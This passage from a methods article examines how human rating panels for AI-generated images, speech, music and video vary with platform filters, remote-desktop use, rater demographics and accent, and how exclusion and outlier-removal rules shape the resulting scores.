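| The same, plus a three-question skills test | 0.37 | 2.71 | 4.32 | 1.61 | 20 seconds |
| Masters badge only | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 | 1.93 | 25 seconds |

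Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.11 with the loosest filter to 0.53 with the Masters badge, and the gap in scores between photographs and generated images doubled. Alpha compares disagreement over each image with the overall spread of scores, so it tends to rise when raters score photographs and generated images further apart, and the two increases are therefore not independent signs of quality.

The loosest group gave both generated images and photographs the highest averages. Random clicking doesn't explain this either, but automatic 5s would explain it well. If half of the group's ratings were 5s given without looking, and the other half matched the Masters group's averages, generated images would average 3.83 and photographs 4.79, close to the actual 3.81 and 4.78. The same mixture predicts the group's two caption-matching scores to within 0.05 points. This doesn't prove that anyone clicked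 without looking, since workers who glanced at each image and saw nothing wrong would also have given many 5s.

The location filter made the largest difference to agreement. But the Masters group had no location filter and agreed most, so living in an English-speaking country can't be necessary for consistent ratings of realism. The filter may have helped mainly by excluding careless workers who lived elsewhere. The skills test, which covered image quality and matching images to text, hardly changed agreement on realism but raised agreement on caption matching from 0.26 to 0.40. It also left fewer people to recruit.

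The groups may have been small, since each worker could do up to 40 tasks and as few as 15 people could have supplied all 600 ratings for one combination of filters. Otani and colleagues also point out that the criteria for the Masters badge were unclear. Now that the badge is gone, researchers would have to vet and keep their own panel to get a similar group.

### Raters who are not where they seem to be

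A country filter can also change what raters see. A remote desktop lets someone control a distant computer and see its screen over the internet, which can make a rater abroad appear to be in the country a task requires. In their 2025 study of video ratings, Naderi and Cutler followed 1,834 Mechanical Turk raters who were supposedly in the US, and 68% of them connected through a remote desktop at least once over six months. In a similar study on Prolific, the figure was 3% of 3,180 people.

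A remote desktop compresses the video again, which can hide faults in the original or add new ones, whereas a VPN leaves the video intact. After applying their usual checks, Naderi and Cutler tested the effect with 46 raters, two-thirds of whom used remote desktops. The remote raters scored blur differently from the others at six of seven levels. They also missed severe freezing, in which half the frames were stuck in runs of five.

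A rater using a remote connection may be watching closely, but the comparison video may have frozen too, or the rater may have blamed the stutter on the connection. Chiang et al. and Otani et al. both relied on Mechanical Turk's country filter, so some of the differences they found between locations could be due to equipment. Remote connections might help explain why the US group in the speech tests heard so little difference between systems. However, Naderi and Cutler tested only video, and the effect on sound may be smaller.

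They developed two ways to find raters who use a remote desktop. The first relies on browsers signaling web pages to reduce visual effects during a remote session, which a page can detect automatically unless the user has changed the default settings. The second asks raters to compare two pairs of videos, where one video in each pair has frozen frames, and measures how many frames their computer drops. Of the people this test classed as not using a remote desktop, 86% were not using one.

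Naderi and Cutler then repeated a video test five times on each platform, using Mechanical Turk raters they had already checked for remote-desktop connections and Prolific raters with similar experience and approval rates. The average scores for each type and level of damage correlated at 0.99 between runs on the same platform and 0.96 between platforms. The platforms can therefore give very similar results once researchers control for location, experience and equipment, although Prolific raters still gave frozen videos significantly lower scores than Mechanical Turk raters did. It is unclear how much the remote-desktop check contributed, because they don't report the correlation between platforms without it.

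The supply of suitable people was very different. An average run had 157 raters on Prolific but only 21 on Mechanical Turk.

### English and Japanese raters

The clearest evidence that attentive groups can hear the same speech differently comes from *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026). Onda, Fukayama and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers through Prolific and 160 native Japanese speakers through Lancers, a Japanese platform. Both groups scored English sentences read by 20 Japanese learners of English and four Americans. Each recording came in four versions: one was only cleaned up by software, and the other three were also taken apart and rebuilt by different programs.

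Onda and colleagues also gave both groups the same gold questions. They hid two extremely unnatural clips, with the pitch of the voice held constant, in each session. They kept only people who rated both clips 1 or 2, and recruited until they had enough. Each of the four versions of the rating question went to different raters. The table gives the average scores for the cleaned-up recordings, all of real people.

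| Question | American speech, English raters | American speech, Japanese raters | Japanese-accented speech, English raters | Japanese-accented speech, Japanese raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How natural? | 4.28 | 4.23 | 2.75 | 3.33 |
| How human-like? | 3.95 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 3.65 |
| How natural as native speech? | 3.96 | 4.18 | 2.51 | 2.78 |
| How natural as non-native speech? | 3.96 | 3.54 | 2.91 | 3.10 |

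When asked how natural the speech sounded, the groups scored the Americans almost identically, but Japanese raters scored the Japanese speakers 0.58 points higher. If they had been more generous in general, they should have scored the Americans higher too. Random clicking could not have raised the average for accented speech above 3. The groups differed in both language and platform, but it is hard to see how using Lancers would raise scores only for Japanese accents. A more likely reason is greater familiarity with the accent, as Onda and colleagues suggest.

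Both groups ranked the four versions in largely the same order, so either group could help a developer choose a program for rebuilding speech. But if researchers compare systems whose accents differ in strength, the choice of raters could determine which system scores highest. The wording of the question also matters, as the groups differed by 0.76 points on how human-like the accented speech was but by only 0.19 on how natural it was as non-native speech.

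Earlier contests between voice conversion systems, which make one person's voice sound like another's, found a similar mixture of agreement and difference. *The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2023* (2023) reports correlations of 0.92 to 0.985 between the scores of English and Japanese raters, but the Japanese raters could hardly tell the best systems from natural singing. English raters distinguished about as many systems on naturalness as Japanese raters did, with only a third as many ratings. In *Voice Conversion Challenge 2020* (2020), the two groups' scores also correlated well, but English raters gave lower scores to three systems whose speech was very hard to understand.

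The 2023 contest had about 25 systems in each task, and they varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The two groups could still rank good systems differently when those systems are close in quality.

### Experts and general raters

Experts and the general public may also judge different things. *TTA-Bench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten systems that generate sounds from written descriptions. Three women from music schools and ten graduates from varied backgrounds rated the clips from 1 to 10, and three people from each group scored each clip. The researchers recruited the general group themselves and trained both groups with examples and a trial run, so the study is weak evidence about raters on a crowdsourcing platform.

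In the main test, the experts' and the general group's rankings of the systems had a correlation of 0.86 for usefulness, 0.59 for sound quality and 0.36 for how well the sound matched the description. AudioLDM 2, for example, came first for sound quality with the experts and sixth with the general group. The results don't establish which qualities experts and the public agree on most, because the test had only ten systems and three experts. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.35 to 0.8 for the match with the description and from 0.5 to 0.97 for usefulness, and each expert's taste makes up a third of the experts' score.

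*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) shows how the design of a test can exaggerate the difference between experts and crowds. The study used 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model. Three English teachers gave the human stories 3.82 for relevance to the prompt and the GPT-2 stories 2.54. Mechanical Turk raters gave the human stories 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46 on three different days, and a separate group gave the GPT-2 stories 3.44.

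Haste was part of the problem, since on average 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. Removing their ratings from one day's data raised the human stories' coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. But the teachers had also rated both kinds of story, a week apart, while each crowd rater had seen only one kind. When Karpinska and colleagues showed new crowd raters both kinds side by side, the gap in relevance scores grew to 0.79 points. Much of the teachers' apparent advantage may have come from being able to compare the two kinds, although seeing two stories together may also exaggerate the difference between them.

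## How ratings vary with raters' age, gender, ethnicity and experience

Raters in two countries may score the same speech differently because of language, headphones, age or taste. Researchers can narrow down the cause by recording raters' traits and comparing people who differ in only one of them. The fullest study of this kind is about harmful images, which people probably disagree about more than they do about hiss or blur.

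### Thirty groups judging harmful images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) present DIVE, a set of judgments on how harmful people found 1,000 images from text-to-image generators. They used Prolific to recruit 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of gender (men or women), age (18–27, 28–43, or 44 and over) and ethnicity (Black, White, Latino, South Asian or East Asian). The main analysis uses the 637 people who passed the quality checks.

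The groups are about the same size, so a comparison of women with men can't be distorted by, for example, the women being younger. But the panel doesn't match any real population. Everyone lived in the US or UK, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education and had agreed to see harmful content.

The images came from a contest in which people used innocent-looking prompts to try to make image generators produce harmful pictures. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that had divided trained safety raters, so their results apply to disputed cases and may exaggerate how much groups would differ over ordinary output. Each person scored about 50 images from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

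To compare women with men, the researchers took raters of the same age group and ethnicity who had rated images on the same topic. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen score from a woman was higher than one from a man. They did this for every combination of age, ethnicity and topic and averaged the results, giving more weight to combinations with more ratings. A chance of 0.50 means no difference. The test normally counts a tie as half, so 0.55 means that in every 100 comparisons, the woman's score is higher 10 more times than the man's is. For age and ethnicity, the table shows the two groups that differed most on harm to self.

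| Groups compared | Average harm to self | Chance that the first group scores higher (harm to self) | Chance that the first group scores higher (harm to others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 1.20 and 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 and 44 or over | 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences are small, and the one for age is close to zero. All of them are statistically significant (p < 0.01) because the dataset is large. The test as described also doesn't account for each person giving about 50 ratings, so the p-values are probably too small. The gender and ethnicity effects would most likely still be significant after correcting for this. If raters' personal averages had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the gap in harm to self would be about 3.6 times its standard error for gender and 4.3 times for ethnicity, but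 only 0.1 times for age.

Carelessness might explain the differences, though the researchers checked for it in two ways. The five attention checks were harmless pictures, such as a photo of an Irish dog, which raters should have scored "not at all harmful". Someone who gave every image that score would pass all five, so the researchers also flagged anyone who chose it more than 35 times and reviewed their answers by hand.

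Some raters who automatically gave zeros may not have been screened out, but they can't explain the gender gap. If men differed from women only in giving more automatic zeros, their averages would be lower by the same proportion on both questions. Instead, men's average was 21% below women's for harm to self and only 7% below for harm to others.

The researchers also simulated how often the choice of group would change a verdict. They repeatedly drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, and used each average to classify the image as safe or unsafe. Of the 450 images about bias, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that everyone else passed. A company that relied on five raters per image would get the same verdict on most images whichever group it asked, but it could miss some that particular groups find offensive.

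*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same effects of gender, ethnicity and age. The group averages in the two papers are identical to two decimal places, so the earlier paper evidently uses the same ratings and does not independently confirm the effects.

The 2024 paper also compares the larger panel with trained safety raters, who passed many images about bias that the panel found harmful. Training may explain the difference, but so may background, which can't be ruled out because nobody recorded the trained raters' demographics. The paper also used a language model to summarise comments from Black, East Asian and White women. In these summaries, White women often justified their scores by the possible effect on other people. Only 8.4% of all ratings came with a comment,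 so this finding is only suggestive.

### Gender, age and technical quality

In *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality* (Ghadiyaram and Bovik, 2015), more than 8,100 people on Mechanical Turk gave over 350,000 ratings of the quality of 1,162 photographs. Men and women gave similar scores, as did people of different ages and people using different devices.

However, Ghadiyaram and Bovik compared groups on only five photographs. They also held the other traits constant, so the comparison by gender used only people aged 20 to 30 at desktop computers, sitting 15 to 30 inches from the screen. An average photograph had 175 raters, and few of them would have met all these conditions. Ratings of one photograph typically had a standard deviation of 19 points on the 100-point scale. If 20 men and 20 women rated a photograph, their averages would have to differ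 by about 12 points to stand out from chance. The study therefore rules out only large differences on those five pictures. Ghadiyaram and Bovik also suggest that a picture's content might appeal to one group more than another.

A newer study of speech, *MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026), did find that men consistently gave higher quality scores than women. The gap was widest for poor-quality speech and shrank as quality improved, so subtracting a fixed amount from men's scores would not remove it. Software trained on the combined ratings made predictions closer to men's standards.

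Ren and colleagues found that men scored poor speech higher than women did, and that the gap narrowed for good speech but did not reverse. Random clicking pulls averages towards 3, so it could explain men's higher scores for poor speech, but it would also have pulled their scores for good speech below women's.

Age had a larger effect in a test of software that makes film and television dialogue clearer. In *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages*, Torcoli, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the hearing of 40 people aged 20 to 30 and 67 people aged 60 to 95, and had them score clips from 0 to 100. The younger raters' scores separated all four enhanced versions, with gaps of 4.4 to 21.9 points between them. The 21.9-point gap shrank to 8.4 points or less in every older group, including older people with normal hearing.

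Hearing loss lowered all scores by 10 to 18 points compared with those of older people with normal hearing, but it had little effect on how much the gaps shrank.

An older rater who gives every system a similar score looks much like someone clicking at random, because both reduce the score differences between systems. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the older raters' similar scores in this study, because an experimenter supervised every session and these raters distinguished the versions about as well in the second half as in the first. Torcoli and colleagues warn that screening out people whose scores differ little between systems could bias panels of mixed ages.

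Age may not be the only cause, because the younger raters took the test on campus and the older ones took it at home. Most clips were also in English, which the older raters, all living in Flanders, knew less well. Among the older raters, however, familiarity with English had almost no correlation with how far the gaps shrank. Of these 67 raters, 17 distinguished the systems much as younger people did, so age alone is a poor predictor of how an individual will rate.

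### Accent and language

Onda and colleagues' study of English and Japanese raters showed that people can favour a familiar accent. *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026) found a smaller effect with 24 systems that rebuild or clone voices. Raters who shared the speaker's accent gave an average naturalness score of 3.62, compared with 3.49 from other raters. The averages were 4.24 and 3.96 when raters judged whether a clip had the same accent as a recording of the speaker.

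These results are based on 25 people, of whom 19 had American accents and one had a Scottish accent. Raters who shared the speaker's accent were therefore mostly Americans listening to Americans, and the American clips may simply have been better.

The gap in naturalness ratings was nearly the same for real recordings (0.12 points) as for all clips (0.13 points). It probably became statistically significant for all clips only because there were far more ratings. Huang and colleagues instead conclude that the effect appeared only when synthetic clips were included. They suggest that the systems learned mainly from American speech and so sound more natural to Americans.

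They also report that people with different accents ranked the systems fairly similarly, with average correlations between 0.52 and 0.90 for naturalness. These averages leave out every pair of groups whose correlation was not significant, so they overstate the agreement.

Ratings also depend on the question raters are asked. Onda and colleagues correlated the Japanese speakers' proficiency in English with the scores their speech received. When raters judged how natural the speech sounded, the correlation was 0.52 for both English and Japanese raters, so both groups marked down stronger accents to a similar extent. When they judged how human-like it sounded, the correlation fell to 0.43 for English raters and 0.33 for Japanese raters. People who know an accent well may find it easier to separate the accent from faults in the software, but only when they are asked how human-like the speech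 sounds.

Language may matter less when people rate purely technical faults. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* cites a study of speech codecs that found no significant difference in ratings between languages, although people spent longer on high-quality clips in a foreign language.

### Musical training

In *TASTE* (2026), which tests a system that writes piano music from a description, 22 people rated clips from 1 to 5. Those with more musical training tended to give lower average ratings (a correlation of −0.48). With so few raters, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.75 to −0.07. Raters with less than two years of training and raters with more both ranked the reference music first and the same system second. Both groups were also about 78% accurate at matching the music to its description.

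*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) measured the emotions that music evoked rather than its quality, and found no overall effect of general musical experience. People who reported excellent experience with AI-generated music gave higher scores. Those who reported poor, average or good experience did not differ significantly from the comparison group, so the result may reflect the enthusiasm of a few fans.

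### Telling real from generated

Older people were much worse than younger people at telling AI-generated portraits from photographs. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw one portrait at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. The AI-generated portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyses what appear to be the same data, from 1,667 people. It measures sensitivity (d′), which is 0 for guessing and rises as people get better at telling the two kinds apart. Average d′ was 2.33 for people in their twenties, 1.76 for those in their forties and 0.87 for those in their sixties.

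If raters don't favor either answer, a d′ of 2.33 means they are correct about 88% of the time, and a d′ of 0.87 means about 67%. An error-rate score like HYPE's would therefore be about 12% with raters in their twenties and 33% with raters in their sixties, so a developer could nearly triple a generator's score by recruiting the older group.

Participants of every age were about equally inclined to answer "real" and "AI", so the older ones weren't simply more trusting. Random clicking would also lower d′ without favouring either answer, but it would explain the whole difference between age groups only if about 55% of the answers from people in their sixties were random, which is hard to believe.

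Which pictures raters see can matter more than their age. Accuracy averaged about 85% in that experiment but 54% in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), which also used portraits.

There is less evidence on how ratings vary by country. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* cites Frank and colleagues (2024), who found that people in several countries could hardly tell generated images, audio and text from human-made ones. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance. Country could still make a difference, because a test can't reveal differences between groups if it is too hard for all of them.

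### When the mix of raters decides the winner

In a hypothetical example, all raters listen carefully. Those under 60 give two synthetic voices, A and B, average scores of 4.2 and 3.8. Those aged 60 and over find A too fast and give it an average of 3.4, but they give B 4.0.

| Share of raters under 60 | MOS of A | MOS of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.04 | 3.84 | A |
| 60% | 3.88 | 3.88 | Tie |
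| 50% | 3.80 | 3.90 | B |
| 30% | 3.64 | 3.94 | B |

A leads by 0.4 among raters under 60 and trails by 0.6 among older raters. If p is the share of raters under 60, A's overall lead is 0.4p − 0.6(1 − p), or p − 0.6, so A wins when more than 60% of the raters are under 60. Two researchers could use the same clips, question and attention checks and still get different winners because their raters differ in age.

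When researchers report their raters' ages, readers can see whom the scores represent. For *HPSv3* (2025), a system that predicts which images people prefer, 89% of raters were aged 18 to 40, and the paper says this helps to capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". A company designing images for pensioners can therefore see that the scores may not reflect its audience.

Researchers can also reweight the scores. Suppose 80 of a panel's 100 raters are under 60, but only half of the product's customers are. Each younger rater should then get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each older one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Reweighting turns A's lead of 0.2 points into a lead of 0.1 for B.

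Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on 20 people. The precision of a weighted average depends on the effective number of raters, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 100²/(80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 64. If individual raters' preferences between A and B have a standard deviation of 1 point, B's lead has a standard error of 0.125 and could easily be due to chance. Reweighting has therefore removed A's false lead without showing that B is better.

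The most informative step is to check the ranking within each group. In the example, neither voice suits everyone, so the developer might offer both.

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), 550 US adults rated the attractiveness of 760 generated and 614 photographed faces on a scale from 1 to 7. Faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher than the photographed faces, by 0.34 to 2.06 points depending on the generator.

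The paper reports the raters' gender, age, ethnicity and whom they were attracted to. Half were women, 42% were White, 19% Asian, 17% Black and 14% Hispanic. All lived in the United States and only 6% were 65 or older, so the scores mostly reflect the judgments of Americans under 65.

Alvero and colleagues checked the face ratings within groups defined by attraction. Men attracted to women still scored generated male faces 0.85 points higher than photographed ones, and women attracted to men scored generated female faces 1.37 points higher, so sexual attraction doesn't explain why generated faces scored better. The paper doesn't break these ratings down by the raters' age or ethnicity, and readers can't work that out from the demographic table.

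Readers can correct a score for the makeup of its raters only if researchers publish either the scores for each group or the individual ratings linked to raters' traits. A demographic table might show that 80% of the raters were under 60, but readers can't reweight the result without also knowing how each age group voted.

### Why group differences are easy to misread

Groups are often too small to compare. *CulturalFrames* (2025), which breaks down rankings of image generators by country, had 25 to 83 raters in each of ten countries. Comparing groups also takes more raters than measuring an overall preference. If a panel splits into two equal groups, detecting a difference between their preferences takes four times as many raters as detecting an overall preference of the same size.

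When many groups are compared, some will appear to differ by chance. In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people in each of 41 overlapping groups agreed more with one another than with outsiders. At the usual 5% level, about two groups would show a significant result by chance. Twelve did, but only three remained significant after correcting for the number of tests: Black raters as a whole and the two younger groups of Black raters.

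Researchers can also mistake a significant result in one group for a difference between groups. In a separate hiring experiment, Alvero and colleagues found that people who had seen attractive AI-generated faces later rated real job candidates lower. The effect was significant when men were analyzed separately, but a direct comparison did not show that it was stronger in men than in women. The researchers rightly do not conclude that men react more strongly.

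Ratings can differ between broad groups for reasons other than the trait used to group the raters. Men made up 78% of the Chilean raters in *CulturalFrames* and 32% of the Chinese ones, and the average age ranged from 31 in Chile to 44 in Japan, so an apparent national preference could partly reflect gender or age. DIVE's "East Asian" group combines two Prolific categories, East Asian and Middle Eastern, whose members may have little in common. Differences between age groups can also reflect hearing, eyesight or the kind of screen people own, and researchers interested in these should measure them directly.

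Raters also report most of these traits themselves. If 10% of the people in each of two equal groups misreported their group, any difference between the groups would look a fifth smaller than it is. People who lie to qualify for a study may distort the results more, since they are unlikely to be a random sample of its raters.

Raters in the same demographic group still disagree a great deal. Inter-rater agreement in DIVE was 0.24 across all raters and only 0.33 in the group that agreed most, Black raters aged 18 to 27, out of 41 groups. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) collected ratings of how beautiful people found art, fashion and landscapes. Its 129 raters were nearly all Japanese or Chinese, and 85% had a university degree, but the intraclass correlation for single ratings was only 0.19 to 0.24. About four-fifths of the variation in scores therefore came from something other than differences between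 the pictures. Recruiting demographically similar people does not produce a panel that agrees, and an unusual score from one member of a group is weak evidence that the person was careless.

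## Which raters published studies remove, and what removal does to the results

If an unusual score is only weak evidence that a rater was careless, researchers need another way to decide whose ratings to keep. Their rules vary widely, as five evaluations show.

In *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025), Thomas, Lim and colleagues had Mechanical Turk raters score generated videos of people exercising or playing sport. Raters answered one question about whether the video showed the intended action and another about how natural the movement looked. In *LINA-SPEECH* (2024), Lemerle, Obin and colleagues tested a voice-cloning system on Prolific. For *Polyphonia* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues recruited people from the music-research community and music forums to judge software that swaps one instrument in a recording for another. *SCOOTER* measured whether people notice changes made to photographs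 to fool image-recognition software. In *Unifying Image Quality Assessment Datasets* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues ran a supervised laboratory test to build the MOSAIQ-500K dataset.

| Study | Who was removed | Raters kept | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, step 1 | People whose scores for repeated videos were inconsistent | 207 of 246 | To check that responses are consistent |
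| Step 2 | People with many extreme scores, both high and low, or fewer than ten videos rated | 193 | To remove statistically unreliable raters |
| Step 3 | People whose scores had a rank correlation below 0.55 with the others' average | 121 (action), 141 (movement) | To balance reliability against keeping raters |
| Lemerle and colleagues | Non-native speakers; anyone who rated real speech below 3, finished in under 3.5 minutes, or had an average more than two standard deviations from the overall mean | 126 of 165 | To keep only qualified raters |
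| Li and colleagues (music) | People who failed on obvious real samples or took an unrealistic time | 37 of 50 | To protect the integrity of the results |
| *SCOOTER*, first experiment | People who got at least one of five colour plates, two of six comprehension pairs or two of six attention checks wrong | 74 of 128 | To ensure that raters can see colours, understand the task and pay attention |
| Yang and colleagues (laboratory) | People who gave widely different scores to the same image, for more than two of six repeated images | 40 of 42 | To remove unreliable raters |

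The share of raters lost ranges from 5% in the laboratory to 51% for the question about actions. These figures don't measure how common carelessness was. Of the 54 people lost in *SCOOTER*, 33 failed the colour or comprehension test before the main task, 16 left at once, never started or had technical problems, and only five failed the attention checks.

The written rules are also unclear in places. Thomas and colleagues say they first kept people within the 95th percentile for consistency. Applying that cutoff once would remove about 12 of 246 people, but they removed 39. They may have applied it separately to each video or question.

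### Rules that don't depend on which system wins

Checks that tell raters which answer to give, test their colour vision or repeat a sample can identify unreliable raters without favouring any system, because two people with opposite tastes can both pass them.

*SCOOTER* hid six attention checks among 106 images. Three contained a written instruction, and three were photographs so badly damaged that raters should have called them modified. Someone clicking at random on the five-point scale would pass these checks less than 1% of the time. The comprehension test was easier to pass by luck, because someone guessing which picture in each pair had been altered would get at least five of six right 11% of the time. The researchers altered the test pictures by hand so that it would not favour people who could recognise the faults of one particular attack.

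Such rules still remove some honest people. The colour test allowed no mistakes, so someone who misreads one plate in 50 would fail it about 10% of the time. In the first experiment, 17 of the 128 people failed, although Prolific's filters had already excluded anyone who reported being colour-blind. *SCOOTER* treats this as evidence that people misreport their eyesight. Some probably did, but poor screens and slips could also explain some of the failures.

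Rules based on repeated samples assume that people's opinions stay much the same during a session. Yang and colleagues allowed for differences in how people use the scale by counting two scores for the same image as inconsistent only if they differed by more than 1.25 times the standard deviation of that person's ratings. The limit is therefore 25 points for someone whose ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 10 points for someone with a standard deviation of 8.

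Researchers who set time limits assume they know how long careful work takes. Lemerle and colleagues' limit of 3.5 minutes was half the median time, which seems reasonable. In the music study, Li and colleagues excluded raters whose times were far from an estimated 25 minutes, but they don't give the limits, so their rule is harder to judge. Raters answered three questions about each of eight versions of 15 pieces, or 360 questions in all. If the clips lasted ten seconds, hearing each version once would take 20 minutes, so a careful rater who replayed many clips might have been excluded.

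### Rules that require real recordings to score well

Lemerle and colleagues removed anyone who rated even one real recording below 3 for naturalness. This assumes that no attentive person could find real speech unnatural. They had asked raters to ignore background noise, so a rater who forgot this instruction and gave a noisy real recording a 2 would have been removed for misunderstanding the question.

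The rule also changes the scores directly. Suppose 10% of raters give a real recording a 2, 20% a 3, 40% a 4 and 30% a 5. The average is 3.9. Removing the people who gave it a 2 raises the average to 4.1. If a synthetic voice has the same spread of scores, and opinions of the two recordings are unrelated, its average stays at 3.9. The rule has created a gap of 0.2 points between two samples that raters scored equally.

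In their main test, Lemerle and colleagues report an average of 4.26 for real speech and 4.18 for their own system. The rule probably worked against their system in this comparison, so it doesn't explain the good result. But it makes 4.26 a poor measure of what ordinary listeners think of real speech. Comparisons between synthetic voices are less affected, because the rule doesn't require any particular one to score well.

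A single low score is also weak evidence of carelessness. A rater who scores 5% of real recordings below 3 has a 14% chance of giving at least one such score in three recordings. Requiring two such scores, or using only recordings that almost everyone in a separate test rated highly, would remove fewer honest raters.

### Why removing people who disagree always raises agreement

Suppose ten raters choose the better of two clips by tossing a coin, and six choose A while four choose B. Of the 45 possible pairs of raters, 21 agree, or 47%. If the researcher removes the four who chose B for disagreeing with the majority, every remaining pair agrees, even though those six raters also chose by tossing a coin.

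If six of ten careful listeners prefer a fast voice and four prefer a slow one, removing the four turns a 60–40 split into a unanimous vote. A researcher who sees perfect agreement after removal can't tell from it whether the removed raters were careless or had a different preference.

Correlation rules work in a similar way. Suppose half of a large panel's raters each correlate at 0.8 with the underlying consensus, and the other half at 0.4. If the consensus is all they share, the correlation between two raters is the product of their correlations with it, which is 0.64 for two raters from the first half, 0.32 for a mixed pair and 0.16 for two from the second half. The average is 0.36. Removing the second half raises it to 0.64, whether those raters were careless or had different tastes.

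This is a problem for the agreement figures in the video study. Thomas and colleagues report an average correlation between raters of 0.716 for action and 0.710 for movement, calculated after removing every rater whose scores correlated with the others' at less than 0.55. If these figures are averages of the same correlations used to remove raters, they could hardly have fallen below 0.55, however the raters scored the videos.

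The rule would catch nearly everyone who clicked at random, but chance would also affect who stays. If a rater's scores would correlate with the others' at 0.6 over hundreds of videos, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the correlation would fall below 0.55 on a set of 30.

Thomas and colleagues also use the agreement figures as a human benchmark for their scoring software. The software's scores correlated with the raters' averages at 0.61 for action and 0.64 for movement. Both the agreement figures and these correlations depend on which raters stayed in the data.

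Wan2.2 won about 90% of its comparisons on both questions, so the choice of raters probably did not affect which video generator came first. Among the lower-ranked generators, Hunyuan won 42% on movement and Wan2.1 won 39%, a difference of about seven comparisons out of 240. A different exclusion rule could easily reverse their order.

### The case for removing outliers, and the case against

Outlier removal makes the most sense when honest raters have little reason to disagree. If seven raters give a hissy recording a 2 and one gives it a 5, the 5 is more likely a slip or random click than a sincere opinion. With so few ratings per clip, keeping it raises the average from 2 to about 2.4, which could seriously distort the results.

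The benefit of removing raters depends on how unreliable they are. Removing half of a panel makes the average more precise only if the removed raters' squared errors are, on average, more than three times as large as those of the raters who remain. Random clickers can meet this condition. For a clip with a true score of 4.2, their average squared error is 3.44, compared with 0.8 for attentive raters in the earlier example of two systems. A rater whose average squared error is twice that of the others is still worth keeping. Models that give inconsistent raters less weight avoid the choice between keeping and removing them.

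In the video study, each video started with only about 20 to 25 ratings, and excluding raters cut this to about 10 to 12 for the question about actions. If many of the removed raters were only moderately inconsistent, the new averages may be less precise than the original ones, even though the remaining raters agree more.

Yang and colleagues removed two inconsistent people from their laboratory test but kept every score from the other 40, including outliers. They argue that differences from the average often reflect personal preference. They also decided against the screening rule in the ITU standard BT.500, which they say is recommended only for tests with fewer than 20 people. Thomas and colleagues applied a rule of the same form to 207 people in their second step.

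To support the argument, Yang and colleagues tried to predict how far each person's score for an image would be from the average. A model using only the person's tendency to score high or low explained 33.1% of the variation in these differences. Adding features of the image, such as its content, raised this to 40.5%. When the researchers shuffled each person's differences among the images, removing any link between the two, the figure fell to 31.4%. People therefore responded to particular images in partly predictable ways, which random clicking would not produce.

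The gain of about seven percentage points is modest, and almost 60% of the variation remained unexplained. Some of that may be taste the model couldn't capture, and some is probably noise. The test took place in a laboratory, where a researcher first discussed eight training images with each person, so there were probably fewer careless answers than on a crowdsourcing platform. The evidence shows that outlying scores can contain useful information, but not that most outlying scores from online raters do.

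The two positions can be reconciled. Yang and colleagues object to removing unusual scores given by raters who have already proved reliable. A researcher can use repeated samples and instructed answers to decide which raters to trust, and then keep all of those raters' scores.

### What screening removed in a survey of 11,114 adults

Surveys provide much better evidence on what screening does. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center study of 11,114 US adults in November 2024. "Bogus respondents" are people who make no effort to answer truthfully and want only to finish quickly and collect the reward. The study didn't involve media ratings, but anyone who pays strangers online to take part in a study may attract similar people.

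Mercer compared three ways of removing respondents. The first used trap questions about things almost nobody could truthfully claim, such as visiting the International Space Station or using a made-up social network called Fizzypress. One "yes" was enough for removal. The second was an automated screening service that checked people's answers and devices before the survey. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national voter file. Nobody was turned away, so Mercer could calculate the results with and without the people each method would remove.

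| | No screening | Trap questions | Automated screening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants removed | None | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave an unsuitable written answer, such as gibberish | 12% | 7% | 5% | Almost unchanged |
| Average effect of answer order | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

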